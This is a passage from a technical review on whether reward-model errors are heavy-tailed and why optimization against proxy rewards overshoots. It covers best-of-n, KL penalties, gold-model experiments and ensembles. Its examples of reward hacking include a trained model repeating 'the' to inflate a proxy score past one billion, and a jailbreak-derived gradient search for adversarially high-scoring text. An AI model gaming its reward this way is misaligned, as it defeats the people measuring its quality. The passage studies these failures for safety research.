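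The upper limit at 1 explains the negative value of ξ, −1.01. Zhou also attributes the heavy readings to this limit, but by itself it pushes ξ down. The heavy readings more likely come from the other end of the sigmoid. In the pilot, the top tenth of Qwen's scores averaged only about 0.02, so the threshold was close to zero, where the sigmoid behaves like an exponential and makes a light tail look like a power law.

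The logit results are good evidence against a ξ near 1 but weaker evidence that ξ is exactly zero. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile leaves about 300 scores per model, below Zhou's own minimum of 500, and a test with so few scores will miss moderate departures from the fitted curve. Zhou also chose this threshold after seeing the data, because it was the only one at which all four fits passed. Each prompt has only one continuation, so the tail reflects differences between prompts as much as differences between possible continuations of a prompt.

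On the logit scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four checks. Their ξ estimates differed by 0.139, and the intervals did not overlap. Someone who looked only at that threshold would have concluded that the tail shapes differed. But no pair qualified at any other threshold, and this pair failed the stability check because Qwen's estimate moved by more than 0.05. Across a wider range of thresholds, Qwen's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.17.

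The check is strict, however. Near the 99th percentile, the standard error of ξ is about 0.06, which is larger than the movement the check allows. By the same formula, two samples of this size that followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, with ξ = 0, would fail at the 97th percentile about half the time. Zhou acknowledges that the tolerance has no theoretical basis. If a claim fails the check, the data cannot support it, but the difference could still be real.

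At the 99th percentile, the same two models were the only pair with equivalent averages and worst cases. Their estimates differed by 0.095, just under the 0.10 minimum, and the intervals overlapped. Zhou concludes that the study detected no large enough difference in the only pair it could test, which leaves open whether one exists.

Zhou also rescored the same texts by the average negative log-probability that Qwen2.5-3B assigned to each token. This measure has no upper limit and is high when the text is surprising. At the 95th percentile, the estimates of ξ ranged from −0.35 to 0.13, but the Anderson–Darling test rejected the fit for every model at all three thresholds. The highest-scored texts included fragments of computer code, website boilerplate and stray end-of-text markers. Zhou suggests that the tail mixed different kinds of text, which no single curve fits well. The top scores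 of a reward model may be just as mixed, and a logit transform would not fix that.

### How much a sample of 16,000 scores can show

Kwa and colleagues' sample of model-written text contained 16,000 scores, so the top 1% made up 160 scores. If ξ is close to zero, the standard-error formula gives 1/√160, or about 0.08, so a range of two standard errors either side of the estimate is about ±0.16.

| Scores used | Number above the threshold | Two standard errors, if ξ is near 0 |
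|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 800 | ±0.07 |
| Top 1% | 160 | ±0.16 |
| Top 0.1% | 16 | ±0.50 |

An estimate of zero from the top 1% would rule out the Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (ξ = 0.33) but not a power law with a tail index of 7 (ξ = 0.14). Narrowing the range to ±0.05 at the same threshold would take 160,000 scores. Using the top 5% would take fewer, but most of the evidence would then come from outputs that even modest optimization would rarely select. The formula also understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the scores are independent and the threshold is correct.

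## Reward scores of sampled and searched outputs

Kwa and colleagues made the first direct test of reward-model tails, using only reward scores and no separate measure of quality. They chose two open reward models that did reasonably well on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The models were an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha.

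### Random text and model-written text

Kwa and colleagues scored text from two sources. They drew 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens uniformly at random, which produces gibberish. They also had Llama 7B-chat, a language model from Meta, write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting with five random tokens. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They write that Llama 7B-chat scored the random sequences, but their plots show Starling's scores.

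| Text and reward model | Normal Q–Q plot | Exponential Q–Q plot | Hill plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, Pythia 1.4B | Roughly straight | Not shown | Not shown |
| Random tokens, Starling 7B | Heavier than normal | Fits a light or a heavy tail, with one outlier | Near 0.20 over part of its range, erratic elsewhere |
| Llama 7B-chat outputs, Starling 7B | Roughly straight | Bends downwards | No plateau |

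Pythia's scores on random text looked normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's outputs. For Starling, the exponential plot also suggested a light tail. The histogram was skewed left, so the longer tail was toward low scores, which optimization avoids.

Starling's scores on random text don't clearly show whether the tail is light or heavy. The Hill estimate of 0.20 would mean a power law with a tail index of 5, but the same estimator gives about 0.21 for the top 5% of standard normal scores. The estimate also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point, and a single outlier in the exponential plot is weak evidence of a heavy tail.

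Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama outputs because a chat model is a more realistic starting point for training than a source of random tokens. This is the right priority, since their theorems concern scores under the starting model. The sample is still unusual because the texts are short and continue random tokens instead of answering a user's question. The random opening tokens also mean that the sample pools many prompts. Pooling prompts whose scores have different spreads tends to make a tail look heavier, so it is unlikely to explain the light tail here. But if a small share of prompts had heavy-tailed scores, 16,000 outputs might not reveal them.

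### Searching for high-scoring text

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that Starling scores highly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that gets past a chatbot's safety training. The search starts from a sequence of tokens and uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which token replacements would raise the score. It then scores some of those replacements with the reward model and continues from a good one. The search ran for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens and took about eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

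The best sequence scored 2.2377. Llama 7B-chat would produce it with a log-probability of −1339.70, which makes it astronomically unlikely. Whether such a sequence matters under a KL penalty depends on how much score it buys for each nat of divergence. Suppose a trained model behaves like Llama 99% of the time and outputs this one sequence the other 1%. If α is the share given to a sequence with starting probability q, the divergence is approximately α · log(α/q). With α = 0.01, this is

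0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats.

The average score rises by

0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.026.

Kwa and colleagues print minus signs in front of 1339.70 and 0.3329, but their totals only add up with plus signs, so Llama's average score must be −0.3329.

A gain of 0.026 is very small for a divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a model could restrict its outputs to the top 1 in 630,000 by score. If the scores are normally distributed, those outputs average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The sequence in the 1% mixture would have to score nearly 490 standard deviations above the mean to produce the same gain.

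The calculation gives the KL divergence needed to make a single sequence more probable, whereas the construction in the theorem makes all outputs above a threshold more probable together. The divergence it requires depends on their combined original probability, which could be much larger than that of one sequence. Even a large difference in probability has a limited effect, though. If 10¹⁰⁰ equally probable sequences had the same score, raising their combined probability to 1% would still require about 11 nats.

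The best sequence had a log-probability of about −10.1 nats per token, compared with −10.4 for tokens chosen uniformly from Llama's 32,000, so it was almost as improbable under Llama as random text. A dangerous output under a KL penalty needs both a very high score and a starting probability that is not too small, but this search optimized only the score. The result is better evidence that this kind of attack is difficult than that no dangerous outputs exist.

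### What light-tailed scores leave unexplained

Kwa and colleagues concluded that open reward models appear to have light-tailed scores, which suggests but does not prove that their errors are light-tailed. They acknowledge that they searched only a small part of the space of possible texts, so a stronger search method might find scores high enough for catastrophic Goodhart. They also warn that future rewards may be heavy-tailed, because many real-world quantities are.

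Zhou later noted that they had not fitted a generalized Pareto distribution or checked whether their estimates were stable across thresholds. These omissions don't weaken the light-tailed reading of the Llama outputs much, since the normal and exponential plots agree. Zhou also pointed out that Starling's scores have no ceiling, so they aren't distorted the way scores on a probability scale are.

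The result puzzled Kwa and colleagues because Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found overoptimization in experiments with small reward models, and in theory light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not produce it. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent. Training towards overrated outputs may bring out features that people dislike, so that error rises as quality falls. They also suggest that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the OpenAI reward models in the earlier experiments might have had heavy-tailed errors that open models lack.

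We cannot decide between these explanations from scores alone. Light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed error a less likely cause of failure, but overoptimization can still occur for other reasons.

### Artificially heavy-tailed errors

Since neither reward model showed a clear heavy tail, Kwa and colleagues constructed heavy-tailed errors to test whether optimization would fail as predicted. In a simulation of best-of-n, they drew quality and error independently and added them to get the score. The standard deviation was 2 for quality and 1 for error, except for one error distribution with infinite variance. They ran 100 trials at each value of n, up to n = 65,536.

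With normal error, the quality of the selected output kept rising with n. The experiments also covered three heavy-tailed errors (log-normal, and Student-t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom), each with two distributions of quality. In five of these six cases, quality peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, where the error had 5 degrees of freedom and quality followed a Student-t distribution with 10, quality peaked only around the largest n tested. With the infinite-variance error, a Lévy distribution, selection never noticeably improved quality.

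With these standard deviations, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.89 for any error distribution with finite variance, so the correlation does not distinguish the harmless normal error from the heavy-tailed ones.

In the other experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and treated a reward model's score as the true quality. The proxy score was this quality plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to target a KL divergence of 0.5, limited responses to 256 tokens and did not cap the reward. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses contained the word a very large number of times, and the proxy score passed one billion.

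This shows that ordinary training can find the kind of model that the theorem proves exists, but the error here was very large and easy to discover, so training may not usually find one. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on the settings and that capping the reward would have prevented it.

Zhang and colleagues also had to create heavy tails artificially. They trained a small reward model, based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a public human-preference dataset, and its scores looked close to normal. They then raised each score's absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but stretches the tail. If the original scores have a normal-type tail, the chance that an eighth-power score exceeds t falls roughly like exp(−c·t^(1/4)), which is slower than any exponential.

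They describe commonly used open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on prompts like those the models were trained on. Li and colleagues' near-normal scores for solutions to a mathematics problem fit this description, but it applies to outputs sampled without much optimization. When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model under a KL penalty specifically to exploit a newer reward model, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than that of a normal distribution. The tail can therefore change as training moves a model towards different outputs, although this result does not establish a heavy tail in the strict sense and concerns the trained model, not the starting one.

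### Normal mixtures and the Gumbel law

Another way to classify a tail is to look at the distribution of maximum scores. If the shape parameter ξ is zero, the highest of n scores, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a Gumbel distribution as n grows. This distribution gives values below x a probability of exp(−e^(−x)). The limit is a Fréchet distribution for power-law scores and a Weibull distribution for scores with ξ below zero.

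In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) simulated drawing n values from a normal distribution, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that the Gumbel distribution fits the maximum well once n reaches about 32. This confirms that the Gumbel approximation works at moderate n if scores are normal, but provides no evidence that real reward scores are normal. Even a good Gumbel fit to the maximum of real scores would not prove a light tail, because the maximum of log-normal scores, which are heavy-tailed, also approaches a Gumbel distribution.

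Faria and Smith separately examined real reward scores for nine prompts picked at random from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For each prompt, the language model Tülu 3 8B-SFT wrote 1,024 responses and a reward model from the same family scored them. The histograms of these scores had two humps, which Faria and Smith fitted with a mixture of two normal distributions. They report the same pattern for all three reward models they used.

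They suspect that the two humps come from training on preference pairs, which pushes the scores of preferred and rejected answers apart. They suggest that each hump is normal because a neural network's output is a sum of very many terms. That explanation is speculative, since the terms are far from independent.

If the mixture is right, each prompt's scores have a light tail. But 1,024 responses include only about ten scores in the top 1%, so the fit mostly describes scores below that and could miss a heavy tail that begins beyond the 99th percentile.

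For a normal mixture, Faria and Smith assume that the component with the larger variance determines the maximum. If that component produces a share w of the responses, the highest of n scores behaves like the maximum of about wn draws from it. This holds for large enough n, which may be enormous. Suppose one group of answers has scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and an equally large group has mean −1 and standard deviation 1.5. The wider group is more likely to exceed a threshold only if the threshold is above 11, which is eight of each group's standard deviations above its mean. An answer reaches that score less than once in a thousand trillion draws, so at any practical n the highest score almost always comes from the narrower group. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* studies which group produces the highest score when the groups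 are correct and incorrect answers.

### Tails measured from a fixed maximum

*Best-of-Tails* estimates a tail separately for each prompt and uses the result to decide how strongly to favour high scores. After dividing the scores by a maximum, it works with the gap between each one and 1. The model for the highest scores is

Pr(gap ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ),

where κ is a positive number that varies by prompt. It is large when many outputs score near the maximum, the case that the paper calls heavy-tailed.

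In standard terms this tail is bounded. The formula has the same form as the one for sigmoid scores near their ceiling, so ξ = −κ. The table shows what different values of κ imply if the formula holds over the whole range from 0 to 1, as the paper's theory assumes.

| κ | Standard shape ξ | Average score | Outputs within 0.1 of the maximum | Outputs within 0.01 of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
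| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.33 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | −5 | 0.83 | 63% | 40% |

*Best-of-Tails* orders tails from light to heavy in the reverse of the standard order. As κ approaches zero, ξ rises towards zero and the scores become nearly exponential, with mean κ. This is the heaviest tail the model allows on the standard scale, but *Best-of-Tails* calls it light. At κ = 5, which it calls heavy, the tail ends abruptly just above most of the scores. A prompt that *Best-of-Tails* calls heavy-tailed therefore doesn't contradict Kwa and colleagues' finding of light tails.

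The estimate of κ depends on the maximum used for scaling, much as an ordinary Hill estimate depends on the zero point. Suppose the threshold is a raw score of 4 and one of the scores above it is 5. If the maximum is 10, these raw scores lie 6 and 5 below it, and the score of 5 contributes log(6/5), or 0.18, to the average. If the maximum is 6, they lie 2 and 1 below it, and the score contributes 0.69. Reward models trained on preference pairs have no obvious maximum, so the estimate partly reflects the analyst's choice of one.

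The paper plots estimates of κ for 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of varied instructions, with 1,024 responses to each prompt. The estimates varied widely between prompts. Each used 32 scores, the square root of the number of responses, so its standard error is about 18% of κ if the assumed model is right. With 16 responses, an estimate would use four scores and its standard error would be 50%. The paper warns that estimates are noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

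The method compares each estimate with a reference value, κ₀, which the paper sets to the median estimate across prompts. For this plot κ₀ was 0.1, so the median ξ was about −0.1. Belzile and Davison's fits to simulated normal values gave almost the same number, so the typical prompt could have roughly normal scores, although the choice of maximum also affects the estimate.

### From tail estimates to accuracy

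*Best-of-Tails* turns κ into a selection rule. It draws n outputs and picks one at random, with weights that depend on each score s:

weight = [1 + (α − 1)s/λ]^(1/(α − 1)), where α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

The setting λ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. When κ is small, α is near 1 and the weight is close to exp(s/λ). When κ is large, α is near 2 and the weight is close to 1 + s/λ, which favours high scores far less. With λ = 0.1, the exponential rule is about 20 times as likely to choose an output that scores 0.9 as one that scores 0.6, while the linear rule is only 1.4 times as likely.

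The paper tested this on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with three language models and four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. It generated 4,096 responses per prompt and drew smaller sets of n responses from them, with n from 1 to 1,024. It measured true quality by checking the answers. Accuracy rose at first under every rule. As n grew further, best-of-n and exponential weighting typically lost accuracy while the proxy score kept rising, and linear weighting stopped improving early. The adaptive rule generally avoided the decline and reached a higher peak than linear weighting.

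The adaptive rule's advantage depended on the combination of models. It beat all the others for Mistral-7B with a 2-billion-parameter reward model on MATH, a set of competition problems. It only matched best-of-n for Llama-3-3B on multiple-choice questions, and it performed similarly to linear weighting for Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no table of accuracies.

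These experiments are good evidence that best-of-n can overoptimize ordinary reward models, but weaker evidence that κ predicts when it will. Raising every gap to a power c multiplies κ by c but leaves the ranking, and therefore the accuracy of best-of-n, unchanged, so κ alone can't determine whether best-of-n is safe. κ might still be a useful warning sign within one reward model, but that would have to be tested on data.

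The theoretical case for caution at large κ is also shaky. The paper bounds the loss from reward-model error by the size of the error times a distortion factor, √E[w²]/E[w], where w is the weight. At λ = 0.01, the value used in one of the paper's tests, its model of the tail gives exponential weighting a distortion factor of about 1.5 at κ = 5 and about 160,000 at κ = 0.1. With 1,024 outputs, the factor cannot exceed 32, but it is still larger at κ = 0.1. By this measure, exponential weighting is riskiest at small κ, where the paper recommends it. The paper reaches the opposite conclusion by using an approximation that holds for small κ only if κ is also small compared with λ.

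The adaptive rule may instead do well because it is usually a compromise. A prompt with the median κ gets an α of 1.5, halfway between the two extremes. The paper compares its rule with best-of-n, exponential weighting and linear weighting, none of which is such a compromise. Comparing it with a rule that gives every prompt an α of 1.5 would show whether estimating the tail improves the results.

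According to the paper, its estimator can also give misleading results when the score distribution has several peaks. Faria and Smith found two peaks on GSM8K, one of the benchmarks in these tests. In that case, the 32 top-scoring answers may include both good ones and overrated bad ones, and the proportion of each affects accuracy more directly than κ does.

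## Comparing a proxy reward model with a gold reward model

Scores alone cannot separate error from quality, so researchers need a reference for quality. Human ratings are the obvious choice, but measuring a tail takes far more of them than most studies can afford. A common substitute is a gold model, a large reward model whose scores count as the true quality within an experiment. The procedure has four steps:

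1. The gold model labels pairs of outputs, marking the better one in each pair.
2. Researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels.
3. They optimize a language model against the proxy.
4. The gold model scores the optimized outputs.

### The original experiment

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The language model being optimized had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and 6 billion in a few. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, including 10,000 used for validation. It always labelled the output it scored higher as better, so the labels contained none of the noise found in human ratings.

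To make the scores comparable, Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting model's outputs averaged zero. They rescaled the gold scores to have variance 1 and the proxy scores to match the gold model's preference probabilities as closely as possible.

As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues described the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

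- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the optimization method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new results well.

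The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the curve's height is α²/(4β). For example, with the illustrative (not fitted) values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. The gold score is 1.25 at the peak and still 1.16 at n = 60,000, so it declines slowly as n increases. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is βd.

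Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so a language model could be optimized further against them before its gold score fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. The gold scores of the 1.2-billion- and 6-billion-parameter models peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

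Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### What the curves reveal about tails

A useful baseline is the case where quality and proxy score are jointly normal. If quality has variance 1 and its correlation with the score is ρ, the best-of-n winner has an expected quality of ρ times the average maximum of n standard normal values. For n between 2 and 60,000, that average maximum is about 1.28 to 1.35 times d, so the gold curve should be almost a straight line, with α near 1.3ρ and β near zero. A clear bend means the joint normal model is wrong, but it does not show which part of the model fails.

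Gao and colleagues link α to ordinary noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They think β mostly reflects failures on outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping.

Heavy-tailed error can also make quality decline as n grows, and so can light-tailed error that depends on quality. Gui and colleagues simulated both with n up to 512. Quality eventually declined at all six levels of correlation they tried when the errors were independent and Student-t with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, and at four of the six when the errors were normal with the largest spread for bad outputs. In one of the cases where quality declined, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

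Independent heavy-tailed error eventually returns quality to the starting average, whereas dependent error can push it lower. A gold score that settles below its starting level is therefore evidence of dependence. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula falls below zero once d exceeds α/β, but in the example above this happens only at an n of about 200 billion, far beyond any data.

The proxy's own curve is more informative about tail shape. If proxy scores had an exponential tail, the top score would grow like log n, or about d² + 1, and the curve would bend upwards. If they had a Student-t tail with 3 degrees of freedom, the top score would nearly quadruple between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, while d would grow by only 30%. Gao and colleagues found slightly concave proxy curves that seemed to become roughly linear in d. They could not find a formula that fitted these curves well, but the shape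 suggests that the scores have a roughly normal upper tail.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of gold curve for methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Since the formula fits even without a separate proxy, a good fit is unlikely to show whether a proxy's errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

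Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and n went up to 8,192. They also derived a limit on the gold score from the amount of preference data. If quality is normal with standard deviation σ, the gain from M comparisons at a KL divergence of K is at most

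σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and carry no information about the rest. Gains can therefore level off because data run out, without any heavy tail. The highest gold score in the experiments did grow roughly like √(log M). For the smallest proxy, however, this formula fitted hardly better than log M, with R² of 0.992 against 0.990.

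### Overoptimization without heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues offered three explanations for overoptimization despite light-tailed scores: dependence between error and quality, heavy tails that only a better search would find, and heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

Gao and colleagues' proxy curves are evidence against heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models. Such errors would have made the top proxy scores climb much faster, unless the gold scores had an equally heavy lower tail that hid them. Rare outputs that only a search could find are also a poor explanation for a decline under best-of-n, because at n = 1,000 it mostly selects outputs that ordinary sampling produces about once in a thousand draws. Those rare outputs could still matter under reinforcement learning. Dependence fits the evidence better, though none of these experiments measured it directly.

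The favourable theorems of Kwa and colleagues describe the limit of extreme optimization. Quality can also fall a long way before that limit, a possibility they do not discuss. For example, suppose quality is standard normal and the error is independent of it. The error is normal with standard deviation 0.5 for 99% of outputs and 3 for the other 1%. The tail of this error falls faster than any exponential.

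| Score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 1.58 | 2.24 | 1.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Expected quality peaks at a score of about 3.3, falls sharply, and then recovers as the theorem requires. Scores above 5 occur about once in 1,750 outputs, so best-of-n would soon reach the range where quality is low. Expected quality does not regain its peak until a score of about 23, which occurs roughly once in 10¹⁵ outputs, so in practice this light-tailed error would look just like a heavy-tailed one.

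Gui and colleagues proved that expected quality never falls as the score rises if the error is independent of quality and the logarithm of the error's density is concave. A normal error meets this condition, but the mixture does not.

Tail shape can still matter, particularly under a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues tested this by stretching the proxy's scores with the power transformation described earlier, which leaves their ranking unchanged. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt. A stronger reward model, not used in training, supplied the gold scores.

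When Zhang and colleagues trained with stretched scores and a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point. With the original scores, the proxy and gold scores separated much less clearly. Both sets of scores ranked the outputs the same way, so misordered outputs alone cannot explain the difference. Stretching also changes the size of the rewards relative to the penalty, which may explain part of the difference, although GRPO usually limits this by standardizing rewards within each group of outputs.

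Zhang and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in an output's probability more severely. For order a > 1, this divergence is

(1/(a − 1)) · log E[(π/π₀)^a],

where the average is over outputs of the starting model. In the earlier Student-t example, where the KL divergence was only 0.02 nats, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 13.7. In the experiments with orders 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and then levelled off.

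### Misranking the best outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked which of a proxy's mistakes do the most damage. They measured quality by rank, so that an output of quality 0.9 beats 90% of the starting model's outputs. The proxy score is then u = f(V), where f reorders the qualities without changing their overall distribution. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the expected quality of the ideal trained model is

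∫ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)],

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The factor exp(u/β) is largest near u = 1, so mistakes among the highest-scored outputs count most. The KL divergence is the same for every f, which makes the comparison between proxies fair. The table applies the formula to four of them.

| KL divergence (nats) | All ranked correctly | Top 10% in reverse order | Top 50% in reverse order | Top 10% correct, the rest in reverse order |
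|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last column supports the paper's main claim. A proxy that misorders 90% of outputs still works almost perfectly at 3 nats if it ranks the best 10% correctly. The claim that mistakes at the top make performance collapse needs qualification. When the top 10% are in reverse order, the highest-scored output is at the 90th percentile of quality, so expected quality falls only from a peak of about 0.925 to 0.90. Quality declines severely only if the proxy misorders a much larger share or gives top scores to mediocre outputs, as it would with heavy-tailed error.

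All four proxies also have the same score distribution, uniform between 0 and 1, so fitting a tail to their scores could not distinguish the best proxy from the worst.

The paper's experiments used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. An output's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, so it lies between 0 and 1. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller version of GPT-4.1 checked the outputs against them. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two answers and added criteria that distinguished them. The "great" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro or, for the diverse set, from a wider range of strong models. The "good" answers came from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

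The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each kind of rubric. The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The last two columns show how often the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's choice of the better of two outputs, with ties counted as errors.

| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement, stronger outputs | Agreement, weaker outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
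| Refined on 1 good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on 4 great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refining on great answers helped mainly with the stronger outputs, as the theory suggests. But the last step raised win rates while lowering agreement on those outputs, so accuracy on them doesn't fully explain the win rates.

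In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which might have distorted the win rates. However, scores also fell on separate health and finance benchmarks with expert-written criteria.

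These runs show that overoptimization does not require heavy tails. The rubric score and the win rate both have fixed ranges, so if quality is measured by win rate, the difference between them is also bounded.

### Fitting a tail to the residuals

A gold model lets researchers estimate the proxy's error on each output by subtracting the gold score from the proxy score. No one appears to have published a tail fit for these errors. The nearest example is *NoisyGRPO* (2025), which examined the difference between a Bayesian estimate of an output's reward and the observed correctness score used in that estimate. The differences looked roughly normal on a Q–Q plot, although formal tests rejected exact normality. They do not measure reward-model error, because the true reward was unknown.

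Fitting the error distribution directly would require many outputs per prompt from the starting model, each scored by both the proxy and gold reward models. Because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, the analyst would first subtract the model's mean score for each prompt from its scores on that prompt.

Next, the analyst needs to put both models' scores on one scale. One could multiply the proxy scores by the constant c that makes them best predict the gold model's preference probabilities, much as Gao and colleagues did. If c is slightly wrong, the measured error contains a small multiple of quality. This does not change the tail index of a power-law error when the gold scores are light-tailed, but it can create a false correlation between error and quality. The analyst should therefore repeat any test of dependence with several values of c.

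Once the scores are aligned, the analyst can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest residuals at several thresholds, using stability checks like Zhou's. It also helps to check whether the spread of the residuals changes with the gold score, and whether the largest residuals belong to the highest-scored outputs. A badly overrated output can still score too low for best-of-n to select it.

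Aouad and colleagues have already computed both scores for 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, or about 1.05 million outputs. The top 0.1% of residuals would contain about 1,050 values, enough to estimate ξ to within about 0.06 if ξ is near zero and the residuals are independent. Residuals from the same prompt may be related, which would make the real uncertainty larger. Resampling whole prompts would give a better estimate of that uncertainty.

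Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores alone for four prompts. All four distributions were skewed towards low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. A very low gold score can produce a large error even when the proxy score is ordinary, but the skew was moderate and does not suggest a heavy tail.

### Errors that the gold model shares

The main objection to all of these experiments is that a gold model is itself a reward model and makes mistakes too. If the gold score is V + S + G and the proxy score is V + S + P, where V is the true value, S is the error they share, and G and P are their separate errors, then the residual is P − G. The shared error cancels out, however heavy its tail, and outputs that the gold model underrates look like outputs that the proxy overrates. The residual's upper tail can therefore be lighter or heavier than that of the proxy's true error, S + P.

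Gao and colleagues' sample outputs include a likely gold-model error. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n at n = 10 selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which received a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000 it selected an answer that described a pothole as a structural vulnerability, and that answer received a higher gold score, 0.55.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are substantially correlated with one another, so the experiment's results might not transfer to human judgement. The proxy also learns from the gold model's labels, including the mistaken ones, and any mistake it copies counts as correct in the experiment.

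Research on ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, suggests how common shared errors are. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a gold-model setup like Gao and colleagues' and found that combining scores cautiously, such as by taking the lowest one, nearly eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n. Achieving this under reinforcement learning also required a small KL penalty.

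Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that optimizing for one reward model often failed to raise the score from another trained on the same data, which means many errors were specific to one model. Ensembles reduced the problem, especially when their members were pretrained separately. Some failures remained because every member made similar mistakes.

The two results are consistent if the reward models share part of their error. Suppose five reward models have independent errors with a tail index of 3. Averaging their scores makes an extreme error about 25 times rarer but leaves the tail index at 3. Taking the lowest score raises the index to 15, because that score has an extreme error only if all five models greatly overrate the same output. Neither method reduces an error that all five models share, so if the shared error has a tail index of 3, the ensemble's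 error does too.

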